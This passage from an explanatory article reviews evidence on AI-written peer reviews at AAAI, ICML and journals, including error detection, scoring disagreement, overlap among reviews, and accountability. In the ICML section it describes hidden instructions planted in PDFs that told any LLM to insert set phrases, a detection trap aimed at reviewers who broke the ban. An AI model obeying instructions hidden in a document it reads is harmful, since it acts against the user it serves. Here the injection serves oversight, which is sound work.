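| Suggesting better presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting better research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasizing minor issues | −0.38 |

Respondents thus thought the AI reviews both caught and made more errors. Overall, 53.9% found them useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

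In 320 written responses, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. People also complained about nitpicking, excessive length, misread equations and tables, and a shallow grasp of the field. Some worried that reviewers would lose their skills or that authors would write to please the AI.

The survey was voluntary, and authors returned only 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, so the results may not represent the whole conference. Authors were also more enthusiastic than committee members.

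Only 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, but people may not notice such influence. Every paper received an AI review, so AAAI had no comparison group for testing whether the reviews affected decisions.

### The staged system against a single prompt

Biswas and colleagues also compared their system with a single review prompt. They had GPT-5.4 plant 783 errors in 120 papers from the previous year's conference, one per altered copy. "Story" errors affect how a paper presents its problem and contribution. For each type of error, the third column shows what the responsible stage found.

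| Type of error | Single prompt | Responsible stage | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35.3% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 52.0% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 51.6% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 61.1% | 69.4% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 26.0% | 53.2% | 44.8% |
| All | 42.9% | 61.4% | 63.9% |

The final reviews caught 500 of the errors, compared with 336 for the single prompt. Most of the gain had already appeared in the responsible stages, which suggests that asking a model about one kind of problem at a time accounts for much of the improvement. A designer could get that benefit without a panel or a debate.

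Two people inspected a sample of 35 planted errors and agreed that 22 were errors a reviewer should report and nine were too minor. The 22 included five of the six story errors and six of the seven correctness errors, but only three of the seven presentation errors and three of the seven significance errors. The gains on story (32 points) and correctness (15 points) are therefore the most convincing.

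The team did not measure false alarms in this test or give the single prompt an equal budget. The significance stage could also have found the original papers online, since the conference had already published them. The comparison is good evidence that a staged system finds more errors than one prompt, but it doesn't show that the stages outperform eight separate readings by the same model.

### Agents4Science and three very different scorers

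AAAI did not include scores in its AI reviews. At Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025 for papers written mainly by AI systems, three AI reviewers scored the submissions, and human reviewers also took part.

The three AI reviewers disagreed widely. *Research Analysis*, an outside analysis of 315 papers, reports average scores of 2.3, 3.0 and 4.2 on a six-point scale. A paper's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.4 points on average, and by at least three points for 49% of papers. Most of this disagreement comes from differences in leniency, since the most generous reviewer scored papers 1.9 points higher on average than the harshest one.

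When reviewers' scores are averaged to rank papers, a reviewer has more influence if its scores vary more from paper to paper. According to the analysis, the generous reviewer dominates the average of the three because its scores are higher, but adding two points to every paper wouldn't change their order. Suppose a harsh reviewer gives two papers a 2 and a 3, while a generous one gives them a 6 and a 3. The first paper has the higher average because the generous reviewer prefers it by three points, while the harsh reviewer prefers the second by only one.

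The scores show that models can rate papers very differently even if they share many errors, so a conference can't treat wide disagreement among AI reviewers as proof of independent judgment. It isn't possible to tell from the scores alone which of the three judged the papers best.

### One model call against well-paid experts

King and Worthington tested written advice instead of scores. Their human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on draft papers before authors submit them to a journal. The set included 134 reviews of 124 drafts, which were mostly from the social sciences. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

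Each AI review came from one isolated call to Claude Opus 4.8, so this test did not involve a pipeline or a panel. In the "matched" version, Claude received the paper and the instructions the human reviewers had followed. In the "tuned" version, it received a specially written prompt and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

According to Dolan's *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (2026), GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews of each paper, both overall and in up to seven areas, including methods, framing and sources. It compared each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. The tuned AI review won 132 of the 134 overall comparisons, and the other two had no consistent winner, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026).

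A model may favour another model's writing, so King and Worthington also asked three former journal editors to judge ten pairs each. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the editors, who did not know that a model had written one review in each pair, chose the AI review in 26 of 30 cases. The AI reviews also kept their lead over human reviews of similar length and over human reviews that a model had rewritten in the AI's style.

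The check of individual claims is more relevant to trust than these preferences. According to EconoTimes, 5.5% of assessments of claims in the matched AI reviews (57 of 1,039) found the claim wrong, compared with 15.9% for the human reviews (152 of 956). A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it, so a true but trivial complaint would not count.

### What the critics answer

*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects the main objections. Critics say that nearly all the papers were quantitative, that a language model produced the areas of comparison, and that the editors may not have known the papers' fields. Erz also finds a win rate of almost 100% suspicious.

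A win rate measures how consistently a judge prefers one review. A review that is always slightly more thorough could win every time, so a very high win rate is not by itself a sign of error. The objection to the areas of comparison also applies more to the results in each area than to the overall choice between two reviews.

The objection to the editors is more serious because they had not read the manuscripts. They could tell whether a criticism sounded sensible, but probably not whether a review had missed a paper's main weakness. In a later check, GPT-5.5 received the manuscripts and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs. But GPT-5.5 and Claude may overlook the same problems, even though they come from different companies.

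Erz mainly objects to the implication that people could stop reviewing papers because models do it well. He does not dispute that they do, and he has used them for years to check drafts. King and Worthington did not measure whether authors improved their papers after reading the reviews, or what would happen to a field in which AI did most of the reviewing.

This result also raises the standard for multi-agent systems. If a single model call with no tools makes about a third as many wrong claims as a well-paid expert, beating an ordinary human review is weak evidence that a pipeline needs all its agents.

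### Medical and natural-science journals

Other journal comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors who did not know which reviews were AI-written rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. An abstract from the Peer Review Congress, a conference on scientific publishing, concludes more cautiously that AI reviews matched or exceeded human ones on a few key dimensions.

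These results could both be true, because the cardiology editors judged the quality of reviews, while the *BMJ Open* comparison measured the range of points the reviews covered. A model could write a better report than most people and still add little variety when a journal asks it for a second or third one.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues provide better evidence on quality because they had 45 scientists rate criticisms of papers in their own subfields. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did not differ significantly from the top-rated human. Each AI reviewer was a single agent that could open the paper's supplementary files and code.

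The AI reviewers may have benefited from making fewer criticisms. They could make at most five per paper and averaged 4.2, while human reviews averaged 8.8. Adding minor points to a strong review lowers the average quality of its criticisms without making the review less useful.

The scientists also found that the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, whereas King and Worthington found fewer wrong claims in AI reviews. This may be partly because the Harvard study used a newer model. The field may matter too, since many of the mistakes in the Nature-family reviews came from not knowing a subfield's methods. The Harvard study's low error rate may therefore not apply in specialised sciences.

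About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in the human reviews, so one AI reviewer can add something new. A second and third would add less because the three models' criticisms overlapped so much.

### ICML 2026 and the ban that many reviewers ignored

All these comparisons assume that people wrote the human reviews without a model's help, which is increasingly doubtful. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which had two policies for its reviewers. One banned LLMs, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to find strengths and weaknesses or write the review.

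In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM anyway. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use. The true rates are uncertain because the survey left out people the conference had already caught, and respondents may have been unusually candid or interested in the subject.

ICML caught only a small share of violations. It hid instructions in the PDFs for any LLM to include two randomly chosen phrases in its output. This method flagged about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban. ICML then rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the offending reviewers.

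To measure the effect of the policies, the researchers took papers whose authors accepted either one and moved a random 10% of them to the ban. The results hardly differed:

| | Ban | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

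The experiment measured the effect of policies, and the effect of actually using an LLM could be larger. In a second comparison, the researchers randomly assigned willing reviewers to a policy and compared reviews of the same paper. The average scores differed by only 0.002 points (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071). In a sample of these reviews, a detector classified 48.2% as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. If the policy changed only about 13% of reviews, LLM use could still have moved the score of each changed review by about half a point (0.071 / 0.128 = 0.55). If LLM use instead rose from 22.5% to 91.5%, as the survey suggests, the effect could be at most about a tenth of a point.

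The near-zero results are therefore reassuring about limited assistance, but they don't show what would happen if reviewers let a model judge the paper. They also don't show that reviewers remained independent, because different reviewers' comments can become more alike while the average score stays the same.

### Human reviews of the same paper are growing alike

Gusev (2026) measured that similarity in *Twice-Told Critiques*. A model listed the separate problems each review raised and identified those shared by two reviews of the same paper. The overlap is the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list. If one reviewer of the hospital paper raised five problems, another raised eight, and they shared one, the overlap would be 20%.

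At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. It also rose at other machine-learning conferences and at several journals, most clearly at F1000 and PLOS.

LLMs probably caused part of this increase. In 2026–2027, two ICLR reviews that a detector flagged as containing LLM text overlapped 4.5 points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. To test whether similar wording made shared problems easier to match, Gusev had a model rewrite older human reviews without changing their content, which raised the overlap by less than one point. Reviews from before ChatGPT that resembled LLM text did not show a comparable gap either.

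The detector can't show whether the reviewer or an LLM found the problems, though. It flagged 39.5% of human reviews that an LLM had only polished. Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have asked a model for a list of weaknesses and then written the review in their own words, but Gusev doesn't determine whether they did.

Human panels still provide some independent check. A third ICLR review identified an average of 5.46 new problems in 2027, down 11% from 6.12 the year before. That loss is so far much less alarming than the near doubling of the overlap suggests. Guo also found that reviewers' scores at the conference were still only weakly correlated.

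But a conference that adds an official AI review should no longer treat every human review as independent. If two of three reviewers asked an LLM about the hospital paper, and their models misread the same table as the official AI reviewer, the chair may see the same false complaint in three reviews. This also affects research on AI reviewers, because high agreement between AI and "human" reviews becomes weaker evidence that the AI is right as people use models more.

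### Who sees the AI review and who answers for the decision

Current systems differ in who sees the model's comments. At AAAI, authors, reviewers and chairs all saw them. In the ICLR 2025 feedback trial, only the reviewer did. At ICML, reviewers under the permissive policy chose their own tools, so a chair could not see what a model had contributed.

| Arrangement | Who can reject the model's comments | Who is responsible |
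|---|---|---|
| AAAI 2026, separate AI review | Reviewers and chairs | The committee, for the decision |
| ICLR 2025, private feedback | The reviewer | The reviewer, for the review |
| ICML 2026, permitted assistance | The reviewer | The reviewer, for the review |
| King and Worthington's proposal | The author, in a letter, and the editor | The editor, for the decision |

ICML has the clearest rule on blame. Reviewers are fully responsible for everything in their reviews, whatever tools they use, and can be disciplined for invented content. But this rule works only if someone notices the mistake. An official AI review has no individual author to discipline, so the chair who relies on it has to check it and take responsibility for the result.

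Undeclared AI use is a worse problem because the editor doesn't know which comments need that check. In *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, Nesseler (2026) recalls suspecting, as a guest editor, that the reports on a paper came from AI. The chief editor advised treating them as genuine unless the reviewers had declared AI use. The newsletter Scalene reports that nearly 40% of reviews at the journal *Organization Science* now contain some AI-generated text.

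Some researchers want to give AI a larger role. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Bhargava, Bana and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a model as the frontline reviewer, with human oversight and a right for authors to contest its comments. King and Worthington suggest that journals publish an official review prompt. Authors would revise their paper in response to the AI's comments, then submit the final AI review with a letter explaining any remaining disagreements. The editor could compare that review with a second one generated from a secret prompt, and call in human reviewers for hard cases.

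The secret prompt is a sensible precaution against authors who revise a paper until the public prompt gives a good result. AAAI withheld its exact prompts for a similar reason. But Baumann and colleagues want venues to publish their prompts so that outsiders can test the systems. A venue could partly meet both demands by letting independent testers use the system under a confidentiality agreement. The second review should preferably come from a different model.

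Turner accepts that AI may do much of the work of helping authors improve a paper, but argues that an accountable person must decide whether a journal publishes it. That division fits the evidence, since AI was weaker at judging a paper's overall importance than at finding specific problems, both according to the AAAI respondents and in the tests of scores.

*Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) points out that AI checks reward the papers that pass them, even when the checks are meant only to inform reviewers and a person makes the decision. Authors may then put more effort into satisfying the checks and less into better theory or exploratory work. A journal that uses an AI reviewer should look at how its submissions change over several years, as well as whether individual comments are correct.
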